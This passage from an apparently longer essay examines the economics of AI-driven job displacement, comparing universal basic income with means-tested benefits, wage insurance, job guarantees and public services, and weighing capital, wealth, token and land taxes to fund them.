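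One objection is that people can insure themselves by buying shares in the companies that might replace them. If a clerk owned enough of those shares, the gains would make up for the lost wages. But poorer Americans own hardly any shares, and banks don't lend 20-year-olds money to invest against their future wages. Borrowing is also hard after a layoff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, who find that firms automate too much when displaced workers cannot borrow to get by while they adjust, because the firms ignore that hardship.

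As Marinescu's doubts about the winners' goodwill suggest, the insurance argument works only until people know whose work AI has replaced.

### Common knowledge and private property

Language models learned from text and code written by millions of people, most of whom got nothing from the developers, and the methods grew out of decades of research that taxpayers helped to fund. Advocates of redistribution conclude that part of the income from AI belongs to everyone, much as Paine thought the rent of land did. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and Nobel laureate in economics, made a broader version of this argument in 2000. He compared rich and poor countries and estimated that about 90% of income in the rich ones came from shared knowledge and institutions. He thought this could morally justify a flat 90% income tax, but noted that 70% would be enough to run the American government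 and pay every inhabitant about $8,000 a year.

The inheritance argument is harder to apply to AI profits because every developer can use the common stock of knowledge. If access to it were all that mattered, competition would pass its value on to customers through low prices. Lasting profits come from things that rivals cannot easily get, such as chips, sites with enough electricity, or a technical lead. The argument is therefore a good reason to tax land and monopoly profits, but a weaker reason to tax everything an AI company earns. It also makes national dividends harder to justify, because the people who wrote the text live all over the world, and a dividend for Americans alone would leave out most of the people with a claim to it.

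Defenders of property start from how people came to own things. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that if people acquired their holdings fairly and then traded freely, the outcome is just, however unequal. He considered taxing earnings from labour to be on a par with forced labour. An AI investor could add that investors risked their own money while nobody else volunteered to share the losses.

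The comparison with forced labour is least convincing for income from owning machines. Nozick also accepted a condition, adapted from John Locke, that taking things into private ownership must not leave other people worse off. He thought markets would not breach this condition. That view would be harder to defend if machines made most people's labour worthless.

Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel go further in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). They argue that nobody has a right to income before tax, because that income depends on contracts, companies and courts that taxes pay for. Patent law already works this way, giving inventors a monopoly for about 20 years and then giving the public the invention. Their argument leaves the right tax rate open. People who worked hard or took large risks may still deserve more than others, but at a 73% rate, someone with $800,000 above the threshold would still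 keep about $220,000 of it.

### Displaced workers are also customers

The remaining argument for redistribution is that it serves the owners' own interests, because firms that replace their workers might be left with too few people to buy their products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas modelled this worry, and their model gives only limited support to redistribution.

In the earlier example of ten equal firms, a firm that replaces a $100 worker saves $70 and bears $3.50 of the industry's $35 in lost sales, for a net gain of $66.50. The full model adds the cost of installing AI, which rises as a firm automates harder tasks. If a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, installing AI in the next one costs *k*α, where *k* measures how fast the difficulty grows. With *k* at $100, the firm stops when it has automated 66.5% of its tasks, because installation then costs $66.50. If the ten firms decided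 together, they would count all $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%.

The excess automation is

$$\frac{\ell\,(1 - 1/N)}{k}$$

where ℓ is the spending that the industry loses for each automated task and *N* is the number of firms. Here it is 35 × 0.9/100, or 31.5 percentage points. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and automate no more than the joint optimum. With a very large number of firms, each would ignore almost all of it and automate 70% of its tasks, which is the paper's example of firms automating at twice the efficient rate.

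Owners lose from this too. In the ten-firm case, stopping at 35% would raise profits by about $6 for each original worker, while going to 66.5% raises them by about $1. No firm can avoid this by holding back, because its rivals' layoffs would still shrink its sales. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, sees in this Marx's idea that competition forces capitalists to do things that harm them as a class.

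A UBI doesn't change the firm's incentive to automate. Employed and displaced workers receive the same payment, so it adds the same amount to sales whether or not the firm automates the next task. The firm still gains $66.50 from automating it, before installation costs. A tax on profits doesn't change that incentive either, since a firm that keeps 70% of its profit makes the same choices as one that keeps all of it.

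An automation tax of $31.50 a task would charge each firm for the sales it costs its rivals. The gain from replacing a worker would drop to $35, and firms would stop automating at 35%. Payments only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, also reduce excess automation. If they raised the share of lost income these workers recover from 30% to 65%, lost sales and excess automation would both halve.

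Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, backs the automation tax but disagrees with the paper about UBI, which he has long campaigned for. He would let companies avoid the tax by giving staff a four-day week at full pay, cutting prices or paying a dividend to the people they displace. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result does not cover every kind of UBI, and how a government funds one matters. If the money comes from a 30% income tax, a worker who loses $100 in wages owes $30 less in tax, so the worker's spending falls by less than it would without the tax. The treasury is then $30 short. The incentive to automate weakens only if the government borrows the $30 or takes it from people who would otherwise have saved it.

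The result depends heavily on what owners are assumed to do with their money. In the example, the excess would vanish if owners spent half of what they saved through automation on the industry's own products. For the economy as a whole, owners would have to spend or invest nearly all of the saving, because workers spend nearly all their income on something.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show that this depends on the central bank. In their model of a whole economy, workers spend all their wages and capitalists like to accumulate wealth. If policy doesn't react to a wave of automation, consumption drops, firms expect weak sales and cut investment, and output falls even though productivity has risen. If the central bank keeps interest rates low enough for full employment, the same wave produces an investment boom, and workers eventually consume more than before.

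The central bank may not be able to maintain full employment alone. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall at first if everyone is to stay employed. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so the bank must tolerate some inflation. Later, weak consumption may call for interest rates below zero, which the bank cannot set. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. These support workers' incomes and make workers cheaper to employ, so they suit the problem better than cash for everyone. Neither Fornaro and Wolf nor Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas predict a slump.

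Albrecht's more basic reply to stories in which layoffs cause more layoffs is that when supply goes up, prices fall and people buy more. He makes this point in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, which addresses the popular version rather than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's paper. Prices do fall in their model, until customers can afford everything the industry makes. That doesn't remove the excess automation, because each firm still bears only a tenth of the fall in revenue, but it does mean that losses counted in dollars overstate the losses in goods.

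The gap can also close as AI gets easier to install. In the ten-firm example, if *k* fell from $100 to $35, the firms would choose to automate everything even if they decided together. Slowing down would then no longer benefit owners, though it would still benefit the displaced workers. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms in the model would automate too little, which would justify subsidising automation. This seems unlikely for now, because past layoffs mostly led to large and lasting losses of earnings.

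The telltale sign of the trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs, but American corporate profits per unit of output have so far risen sharply. An automation tax in one country could also drive work abroad, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case.

The tax code is a simpler reason to expect too much automation. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective American tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. A firm may therefore replace a worker with a machine even when the machine is no cheaper before tax. The case for correcting this gap does not depend on predicting a collapse of demand.

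### Acting before the jobs go

All of these arguments are weaker if the displacement never comes. World Commerce Review reports no clear shift of income from labour to capital across rich OECD countries, although the American labour share has reached a record low. Heavy taxes brought in now, in response to job losses that turn out to be temporary, could slow the growth that would make later support affordable.

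Rich countries also have many of the necessary programmes already. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that existing welfare programmes can handle any amount of unemployment caused by AI. At any given time, most Americans have no job because they are children, pensioners, carers or otherwise out of work, and countries know how to support them. In his view, productive technologies make the remedies for inequality "easier to implement, not harder".

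That holds only if the government can still collect the money. Taxes on labour bring in two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to Wenger's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026). Mass displacement would shrink that revenue just as more people needed help. A legislature would then have to find new taxes during the crisis, while the new owners lobbied against them.

A government could instead pass the law early and delay the tax. Tax rates on capital could rise automatically if the labour share fell below a set level for several years, and otherwise stay the same. This would commit people before they knew whether they would gain or lose, as the insurance argument requires, and would do little harm if the forecasts were wrong. However, investors would expect the tax and might invest less before it took effect, and a later legislature could repeal it.

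## Why pay everyone cash instead of targeting help, guaranteeing jobs or providing services?

A government that taxes the gains from automation still has to decide who gets the money and in what form. A UBI pays everyone cash. The government could instead pay only the poor, insure workers against losing their jobs, offer a job to anyone who can't find one, or provide essentials such as housing and care directly. Each of these alternatives leaves somebody out, and some stop working if jobs disappear for good.

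| | Who misses out | Reward for extra work | Cost per poor person helped | If jobs disappear for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | People without legal residence or a bank account | Payment stays, but taxes are higher | High before tax, much lower after it | Continues while tax revenue holds up |
| Means-tested benefit | Eligible people who don't claim | Low while the benefit shrinks | Low | Continues, with many more claimants |
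| Unemployment insurance | New entrants, most freelancers, the long-term jobless | Payment stops with a new job | Follows past wages, not need | Runs out |
| Wage insurance | Anyone without a new job | High for taking a job, lower for getting a raise | Low, but many recipients aren't poor | Pays nothing |
| Job guarantee | People who can't work | Pays only for work | Wages and supervision, minus benefits saved | Needs tasks worth doing |
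| Universal services | People who don't need the service or can't reach it | Unchanged, apart from taxes | Depends on the service | Continues while tax revenue holds up |

### Means tests

Suppose a country has 100 adults, 15 of whom have no income, and the government offers each of the 15 a benefit of $12,000 a year. If 12 of them claim it, the scheme costs $144,000, or $12,000 for each poor person it helps. A UBI of the same size would cost $1.2 million, or $80,000 for each of the 15. These figures exaggerate the difference, because better-off people would return much of the money in tax. But if the government had only $144,000 to spend, a UBI would pay each adult $1,440. The three poor people who hadn't claimed the benefit would gain that amount, while the 12 who had would each lose $10,560. Brookings (2019) uses this trade-off to argue that universal programmes do less good than targeted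 ones.

It is realistic to assume that three of the 15 would not claim. About 20% of households eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages in the United States, don't claim it, according to a Center on Budget and Policy Priorities figure cited in Policy Interns (2019). Some people don't know they qualify for a benefit, and others give up on the forms or feel ashamed to claim something that marks them out as poor.

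Like a negative income tax, means-tested help is hard to adjust as people's incomes change. Edwards (2026), in *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 42% of households with less than $25,000 a year said their income varied from month to month. Some benefits also count savings, so a laid-off accountant might have to spend theirs before getting any help.

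A means test also works like a tax on earnings. If a worker earns an extra $1,000, loses $600 of benefit and pays 20% tax, only $200 is left. The effective marginal tax rate, the share of extra earnings lost to tax and withdrawn benefits, is 80%. At that rate, a job paying $15 an hour adds only $3 an hour to the worker's income, before travel costs. Under the earlier example of a UBI with a 30% tax, this worker would keep $700 of the extra $1,000. But someone who gets no benefits and now pays 20% tax would also keep $700, down from $800. The UBI would lower the rate sharply for the small group losing means-tested benefits as they earn more, but raise it somewhat for almost everyone else.

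Actual withdrawal rates vary widely. Until 1996, the main American cash benefit for lone parents fell by at least 66 cents for each extra dollar earned, and for most of its history by the whole dollar. Food stamps fall by 30 cents. The Earned Income Tax Credit adds 40 cents to each dollar that the lowest-paid parents of two earn, and falls by about 21 cents per dollar at higher earnings. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, cite research that found the combined rate was negative at low American incomes and modest where benefits phase out. The 80% trap is therefore less typical of the United States than critics of its welfare system suggest. They also note that two common arguments for UBI conflict, because people who want to end welfare traps hope that more recipients will work, while people who expect a shortage of jobs may be glad if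 some stop looking for work.

A UBI can leave the poorest worse off if it replaces existing benefits. Hoynes and Rothstein calculated how American transfers were distributed in 2016, adjusting for household size and excluding health care. Elderly households received an average of $12,600 per person, households with a disabled member $8,000, families with children $2,200, and everyone else $500. If pensions and public health insurance stayed in place, scrapping all the other programmes would pay for only about a fifth of a $12,000 UBI, or roughly $2,400 per adult. A disabled person living alone who receives $8,000 in transfers would lose about $5,600, while a childless worker who receives $500 would gain $1,900.

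Hoynes and Rothstein accept, however, that a UBI added to existing benefits and funded by progressive taxes would move a great deal of money to the poor, but at a huge cost. Martinelli (2019), in *Basic Income, Automation, and Labour Market Change*, found the same dilemma when modelling 28 European countries. Abolishing existing benefits made many poor households poorer, but a basic income large enough to live on was unaffordable if those benefits stayed.

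For some people, though, existing benefits would be easy to improve on. Even among Americans with the lowest earnings, the typical household with no children, elderly or disabled members got less than $250 per person a year in benefits. Jain Family Institute's *Reweaving the Safety Net* (2020) would replace food stamps and several other programmes with a guaranteed income to reach these households. The report acknowledges that some of the minority of households with three or more benefits could end up worse off.

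### Insurance against losing a job or a good wage

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time. It suits temporary job losses because support ends when the need does, and it gives people time to find work that uses their skills. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes gaps in the American system. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. Freelancers usually don't qualify, and many young graduates don't either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied.

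With wage insurance that covers half of the lost pay, someone who used to earn $60,000 and can find only a $40,000 job gets $10,000 a year for, say, two years. Unemployment benefit stops when a person takes a job, whereas wage insurance starts then, so it encourages people to accept work sooner. It also weakens the incentive to seek higher pay, because each extra dollar earned reduces the payment by 50 cents. *Wage insurance* (2024), a summary of research from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and the New York Fed, calls the policy promising. Anthropic (2026) cites American evidence that it pays for itself by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and raising income tax receipts, but notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

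Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would offer wage insurance to older workers whose new job pays less because of AI. Officials would have to decide whether AI was the cause, and GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can do that reliably. A scheme that covered all displaced workers would avoid this problem and be fairer, since losing a career to foreign competition hurts just as much as losing one to AI.

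Neither kind of insurance is enough if jobs don't return. Unemployment benefit runs out, wage insurance pays nothing to people with no new wage, and the payroll taxes that fund unemployment benefit raise less as payrolls shrink. A government could extend unemployment benefit indefinitely, but that would amount to a basic income for people who once had a job, and young people who never had one would get nothing.

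In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) proposes two schemes at once. One would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The other would pay everyone a small "digital dividend" from a tax on the digital sector. The government could raise the dividend if joblessness persisted. The dividend would do little for a displaced worker at first, but the government would already have a payment system in place and would not have to build one during a crisis.

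### Guaranteed jobs and the Marienthal trial

A job guarantee offers paid work to people who can't find it. Its supporters believe people need work for more than the money. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the Austrian settlement of Marienthal after its factory closed and most residents lost their jobs. Jahoda later argued that, besides a wage, a job gives people activity, a structure for their time, social contact, a shared purpose and a recognised place in society.

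From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered work to everyone who had been unemployed for at least nine months in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. After about eight weeks of training, participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers or joined a new social enterprise, doing work such as carpentry, tailoring and gardening. They earned at least the agreed minimum for their occupation, around €1,500 a month for full-time work. Participation was voluntary, and everyone who was offered a job took it. One participant, a 60-year-old with several degrees who had sent off more than 600 applications in three years, documented the history of Marienthal with the local museum.

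Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired the first 62 participants with similar people and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier. In February 2021, the early starters had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. On a 0-to-1 index of the benefits that Jahoda described, the early starters scored 0.68 and those still waiting scored 0.57.

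Part of that improvement comes from having more money, because the index includes financial strain, which improved the most. Without it, the average gain falls from 0.108 to 0.089. Social recognition improved clearly. Shared purpose and the structure of people's time improved less, and only 43 people answered those questions, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The trial is better evidence that a job makes people feel respected than that it gives them a purpose.

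It also can't fully separate the effect of the job from the effect of the income, since nobody received the same money without working. Kasy and Lehner acknowledge this, but doubt that €390 a month explains such large effects. An experiment they cite, by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, compared paid work with the same amount of cash among 745 people in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. Paid work improved their wellbeing much more. People in a camp, with few other ways to spend the day, may value a job more than most people would.

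In Germany, payments of €1,200 a month with no work requirement gave recipients a stronger sense of purpose, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). But Kasy, in a comment piece of the same name, notes that these recipients were 20 to 40 years old and had jobs when the payments began. The result doesn't show that cash would do the same for a 55-year-old whose occupation had disappeared.

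Over the three and a half years of the Austrian programme in Gramatneusiedl, participants averaged 771 days in work, while similar people in nearby towns averaged 216. Subsidised jobs account for 518 of the 555 extra days, so the programme mostly provided work itself and seldom moved people into ordinary jobs. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in a temporary job guarantee, where the gains came from people moving to new firms and industries. Neither evaluation found that guaranteed jobs displaced other workers, but the estimate for Gramatneusiedl is rough. Total unemployment there fell by about one percentage point relative to similar towns, yet around three in ten of those towns, which had no job guarantee, did at least as well against their own benchmarks.

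*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the version of the evaluation accepted for publication, puts the programme's cost at €237 per participant per month and the rise in participants' income at €102, well below the gap in the first months. The state could have raised their incomes by the same amount with cash for not much more than €102, so the other €135 is in effect the price of whatever else the job provides. Austria's government seems to think this is worth paying, since the finance minister announced €50 million to extend the scheme, according to Lehner and Kasy's *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing* (2025).

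A job guarantee does little for people who are too ill to work or who care for someone full-time. Even in Gramatneusiedl, 80 of the 112 eligible people found a job. A guarantee also needs enough worthwhile tasks, because interviews with participants suggested that the benefits depended on the work being meaningful. Keeping an elderly neighbour company may stay worthwhile however capable machines become. But people would probably get less recognition from a job if they knew that a robot could do it better and that it existed only to keep them busy.

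### Services instead of cash

Universal basic services are essentials that the government provides to everyone free or at low cost, as most countries already do with schools. Edwards, a labour economist, would give Americans free childcare, automatic public health insurance and a better unemployment programme. She calls UBI "deeply conservative and profoundly inadequate" because it takes mass unemployment for granted and leaves the economy's weaknesses in place.

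Equal cash payments work badly when people's needs differ a lot. A payment of $12,000 a year is more than enough for a healthy person's medical bills but far too little for someone on dialysis, whom private insurers would rather not cover. A public health service spends more on people who are ill without testing anyone's income.

Cash also works badly when supply can't grow. If 1,100 households want to live in a city with 1,000 flats, giving them all money for rent will still leave 100 without a flat. Rents will go up, and landlords will get part of the payment. Building 100 more flats would solve the problem. Nicholson, in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, expects a UBI to raise prices in housing and care for this reason. The taxes that fund a UBI would leave richer households with less to spend, so total demand would not necessarily rise, but competition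 for cheap flats probably would.

Automation could strengthen the case for services. If machines make goods cheaper while care still needs people, care will become relatively more expensive, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. A cash payment that only keeps up with average prices will then buy fewer hours of care each year. If people are entitled to the care itself, the government bears the rising cost.

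The argument for cash is that people know their own needs better than officials do. A free childcare place that costs the state $10,000 is worth nothing to a childless worker, and perhaps $4,000 to a parent who would rather stay at home. With $10,000 in cash, the parent could pay for childcare or stay at home. Cash also lets people leave a bad provider, or move to another city without giving up a public flat.

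Whether cash or direct provision is better depends on the good or service. Direct provision makes most sense for health care, and for children, who have no say in how their parents spend a cash payment. Cash is better for food and clothes, where shops compete and supply can grow. A housing shortage is a reason to build more homes, which a government can do while also paying people cash.

Computing power is more like food than health care. Under Altman's "universal basic compute", people could sell their share, but cash would be simpler for anyone who did. A share that couldn't be sold would be little use to someone behind on the rent. Direct provision would make more sense if a few AI companies controlled access and charged monopoly prices, although regulation might also deal with that.

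### Do people owe work in return?

In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), Van Parijs distinguishes formal freedom, the right to do something, from real freedom, which also requires the means to do it. A cleaner with a bullying manager has the right to quit, but that right is not much use if she would lose her home. He concludes that a just society would pay everyone the highest basic income it could sustain, after giving extra help to people with serious disabilities. A job guarantee would also give the cleaner the means to quit, but only if she took another job.

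Critics object that people who share in what others produce should contribute if they can. John Rawls wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu should find a way to support themselves, and Van Parijs replied in the title of his essay on surfers. Stuart White developed this reciprocity objection in *The Civic Minimum* (2003). On this view, people too ill to work owe nothing and raising a child counts as a contribution, but someone who could contribute and chooses not to is living off other people's effort.

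The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise, a "participation income" for everyone who works, studies, cares for someone or volunteers. Officials would have to check, for example, whether a claimant really looks after an elderly relative, which would bring back much of the monitoring that a UBI avoids.

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity argues that requiring recipients to work can only make them worse off, since those who want to work can do so anyway. This doesn't answer the reciprocity objection, which is about fairness to the people who pay. A better reply is that rich heirs can live without working too, and few critics of UBI would make them take a job. The high take-up of guaranteed jobs in Gramatneusiedl also suggests that few of the long-term unemployed are idle by choice, although none of them had a basic income to live on instead.

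Automation would further weaken the objection to paying people who don't work. If 100 people want work and there are jobs for only 60, requiring all 100 to apply only produces more rejections. But everyone still depends on the 60, who may reasonably resent working night shifts while others surf. Raising their pay or shortening their hours would address that resentment better than penalising the other 40.

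If AI could do every valuable task better than people, one person's leisure would no longer mean more work for anyone else. The surfers would live off the owners of the machines, who wouldn't work for their income either, so the argument would be about property rather than reciprocity. Some duties, such as looking after relatives or serving on a jury, could remain after paid work ended, but the owners would have those duties too.

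## What would a basic income cost, and which taxes could pay for it?

Most people who would pay for a UBI would also receive it. Its cost can therefore mean the total the government pays out (the gross cost) or the smaller amount transferred from people who pay more for the UBI in tax than they receive from it to people who receive more than they pay (the net cost).

### Gross and net cost

Suppose three people earn $0, $30,000 and $90,000. The government pays each of them $12,000 and funds the payments with a 30% tax on all earnings.

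| Earnings | Tax at 30% | Payment | Gain or loss | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
| $30,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 | +$3,000 | $33,000 |
| $90,000 | $27,000 | $12,000 | −$15,000 | $75,000 |

The gross cost is $36,000, but $21,000 of that goes back to the people who paid it, so only $15,000 is transferred between people. The Gini coefficient falls by 30%, from 0.50 to 0.35. This matches the tax rate because a flat tax whose revenue is shared equally shrinks the gap between any two incomes by that rate.

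The net cost is what better-off people give up. The gross cost also matters because it determines the tax rate. The person on $30,000 is $3,000 better off, but keeps only 70 cents of each extra dollar earned and may work less.

Before counting the taxes that fund it, a UBI leaves the absolute gaps between incomes unchanged but reduces relative inequality. If the three people each received $12,000 and paid no tax, the richest would still have $90,000 more than the poorest, while the average income would rise from $40,000 to $52,000. Growiec and colleagues write that a UBI without its funding is neutral for inequality, because adding the same sum to every income leaves the variance of incomes unchanged. However, their measure divides each income by the average before taking the variance, and the result falls from 0.88 to 0.52. They allow that the Gini coefficient would change slightly, but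 in this example it falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

Somebody has to supply the extra $36,000 of goods. If the government printed the money while output stayed the same, prices would rise by 30%, which would act like a 23% tax on people whose earnings did not rise. Growiec and colleagues are right that the final result depends on how the payment is funded. For example, a poll tax of $12,000 a head would cancel it exactly.

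The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each one $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion. That is around a tenth of GDP and about three-fifths of what the federal government collects. Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of national income, so funding the payment through a tax on pay alone would mean raising that tax by about 20 percentage points, even if nobody worked less. If pay and benefits fell to a fifth of national income, a tax that raised a tenth of GDP would take half of all pay.

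### When people work and save differently

This arithmetic assumes that a UBI would not change how much people earn and save. Macroeconomists drop this assumption by building a model economy of varied households, setting its parameters so that it resembles the United States, and then introducing a UBI.

*Universal Basic Income* (Daruich and Fernández, 2022) models parents who decide how much to work and save, how much to spend on their children's skills, and how much money to give them when they grow up. The children then decide whether to go to college. A higher tax on labour income funds a UBI of $1,000 a month for each adult, in 2020 prices, on top of existing programmes.

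The tax on an extra dollar of pay rises by 28.6 percentage points immediately and by another 6.1 over time. The variance of log after-tax income halves, but GDP eventually falls by 19.9%. About half of that fall occurs because the capital stock shrinks by 26.9%, and the rest because people work fewer hours and have fewer skills. People who are adults when the UBI starts lose the equivalent of 6% of their consumption on average, although the least skilled quarter gain 1.7%, and people born long afterwards lose 22%.

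Capital shrinks because people with a guaranteed income need less savings to get through bad years, and because higher taxes leave them less to save. Wages then fall and taxes on capital raise less revenue, so the labour tax has to rise again. In a version of the model where the capital stock and the interest rate stay fixed, adults gain from the UBI. Small experiments cannot detect the effect of shrinking capital, since a few hundred recipients don't change a country's capital stock.

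The size of the losses depends on debatable assumptions. The model resembles the American economy of about 2000, when this payment would have cost 18% of GDP. Today $12,000 per adult would cost around 10%, or perhaps 13% if the payment had risen with prices since 2020. The standard model also assumes that working hours respond fairly strongly to pay. When Daruich and Fernández reduce that response by a third, the losses fall to 2.1% for current adults and 11.7% for later generations. Even a UBI of $100 a year causes small losses in their model, whereas making the existing income tax slightly more progressive benefits current adults.

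Guner, Kaygusuz and Ventura (2023), in *Rethinking the Welfare State*, hold the return on capital fixed, so their results don't depend on changes in it. They replace America's non-medical benefits for working-age households with an equal payment to everyone, including children. The payment that gives newborns the best prospects is only about $3,100 a year. Even this payment raises the average tax rate on a couple with two children and an average income from 9.2% to 14.4%, and leaves newborns 1.3% worse off on average than under the existing system. A narrow majority gain, but single women without a degree, who rely most on existing benefits, lose 2.5%. If the existing benefits stay, the best payment is about $490, which improves welfare by 0.1%.

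They get a better result from what they call a negative income tax, which pays $4,700 per person in place of the benefits and replaces the progressive income tax with a flat tax of 19.8%. Newborns gain 0.2% on average, and about two-thirds of them are better off. A UBI with a flat tax would do the same, so the main difference is in the taxes. A married couple on three times the average income pays 21.4 cents on an extra dollar under the current system and would pay 19.8 cents under the flat tax, so highly productive people would have more reason to work. Blei quotes Ventura in the Stanford Social Innovation Review as saying that macroeconomic research shows UBI to be "generically a bad idea", which is too sweeping given his own results.

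Guner and colleagues also ran the flat-tax scheme in a model of the United States in the 1980s, when inequality was lower. It worked better there because fewer people needed a large payment, so the tax rate could be lower. Rising inequality makes transfers more valuable, but it also raises the tax rate needed to fund them.

All these models describe economies that depend on human work, so any tax or payment that leads people to work less reduces output a lot. Daruich and Fernández also modelled a UBI in an economy where workers lose their jobs more often, as they might under automation. Current adults then lose less from a UBI, but later generations lose more. That version includes the job losses but not the extra output from machines, and the remaining workers still pay for everything. If machines did most of the work, shorter working hours would reduce output much less. Lower saving could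 do more harm, though, because growth would depend on building machines, which saving funds.

### What a government can tax when wages shrink

Automation has not clearly eroded tax revenue so far. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) covers 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. In one of its checks, greater use of robots was associated with somewhat lower revenue, especially from labour taxes, but revenue did not clearly fall as a share of GDP. Robots displaced only a small part of the workforce in those years, so this is weak evidence about how AI would affect tax revenue.

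The main alternatives to taxing wages differ in who pays and how easily those payers can avoid the tax. The tokens in the last row are the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure and bill for the use of their models.

| Tax on | Who bears it | How people avoid it | If AI takes over most work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Owners, and workers if investment falls | Shifting profits abroad, not selling assets | Base grows |
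| Wealth | Owners of large fortunes | Undervaluing private companies, moving abroad | Base grows |
| Consumption | Anyone who spends | Buying abroad, spending through a company | Base grows while people consume most output |
| Land | Whoever owns it when the tax is announced | Disputing the valuation | Base probably grows, from a low level |
| Robots | Firms that use them, and their customers | Relabelling machines, importing finished goods | Base grows unless the tax deters robots |
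| Computing power | Owners of data centres, and their customers | Building data centres abroad | Base grows |
| AI tokens | AI companies and their users | Running models privately or abroad | Base may surge, then shrinks relative to income |

### Why a token tax fades and a capital tax lasts

Suppose labour receives 55% of national income, physical capital 40% and AI software 5%. A 30% tax on each would raise 16.5%, 12% and 1.5% of national income. If AI later did nearly all the work, labour's share might fall to 5%, physical capital's rise to 94% and AI software's fall to 1%. The same taxes would then raise 1.5% of national income from labour, 28.2% from physical capital and 0.3% from AI software.

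These numbers are invented, but they follow Growiec and colleagues' prediction that physical capital will end up with nearly all income. If a government taxes that income at a rate τ and shares the revenue equally, then in the long run

$$\text{inequality of incomes} = (1-\tau)^2 \times \text{inequality of capital income before tax}$$

where inequality is the variance of incomes after dividing them by the average. A tax on AI software doesn't appear in the formula because there is hardly any such income left to tax. With τ at 30%, the variance falls by 51%, which is the same 30% cut in every gap as in the three-person example.

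Suppose the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to 10 cents while use rises from one million tokens to 20 million. Spending falls from $10 to $2, so a 20% tax collects 40 cents instead of $2. A government might try to avoid this loss by charging a fixed $2 per million tokens. That would collect $40 if use stayed at 20 million, but the charge would be 20 times the price, and customers would cut back or run models on their own machines.

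*Position* (2026) argues for token taxes, which it considers easy to audit and less harmful to innovation than taxes on computing power or company profits. Both claims are plausible in the short run, since AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. Growiec and colleagues accept that a token tax could at first reduce inequality even more than a capital tax, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. But they warn that companies can easily manipulate the price of AI services. A company that sells AI with cloud storage, for instance, could charge less for the AI and more for the storage.

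The erosion of a token tax's base also depends on software becoming cheap. If one company had a lead that no rival could match, it could keep its prices high, and the tax would keep its base. A government that knew this would happen could rely on the tax for longer. Otherwise, it would do better to treat the tax as temporary and build a capital tax to replace it.

A payment funded by a capital tax has to grow with capital income. In an economy growing at 10% a year, a fixed payment of $12,000 would fall from 30% of average income to less than 12% in ten years. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby against linking the payment to capital income.

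Taxing computing power directly is one form of capital tax. Another proposal, by Larsen and co-authors, is for countries to cap the production of computing power and robots, auction tradable permits to build them, and pay everyone a dividend from the proceeds. Companies would pay before building anything, which leaves less room for evasion. But computing power and robots are the inputs that limit growth, so capping them would leave less income to share, though it may appeal to people who want AI to develop more slowly.

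Growiec and colleagues' comparison leaves out how taxes change saving, which causes much of the loss in Daruich and Fernández's model. The effect of a capital tax compounds over time. At a 10% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $17,400 in 30 years, but to only about $4,300 if each year's return is taxed at 50%. In the 1980s Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd concluded from this kind of reasoning that the best long-run tax on capital is zero, but Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning later showed that the original models do not always imply this. A zero rate would also be hard to defend if capital received nearly all income, because the government would have little else to tax. In practice, a capital tax would need to raise a lot of revenue without stopping people from building machines.

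### Wealth, consumption and land

A wealth tax reaches gains that an income tax misses. If a founder's shares rise from $1 billion to $3 billion and the founder sells none, an ordinary income tax collects nothing on the gain, while a 2% wealth tax collects $60 million on the $3 billion holding. But a wealth tax takes a larger share of returns from ordinary savers than from the most successful investors. At 2%, it takes 40% of the year's return from someone earning 5%, but only 10% from someone earning 20%. Exempting small fortunes would protect most savers. Companies that aren't on the stock market are harder to value, and a founder with little cash may have to sell part of the company to pay the tax, unless the government accepts shares.

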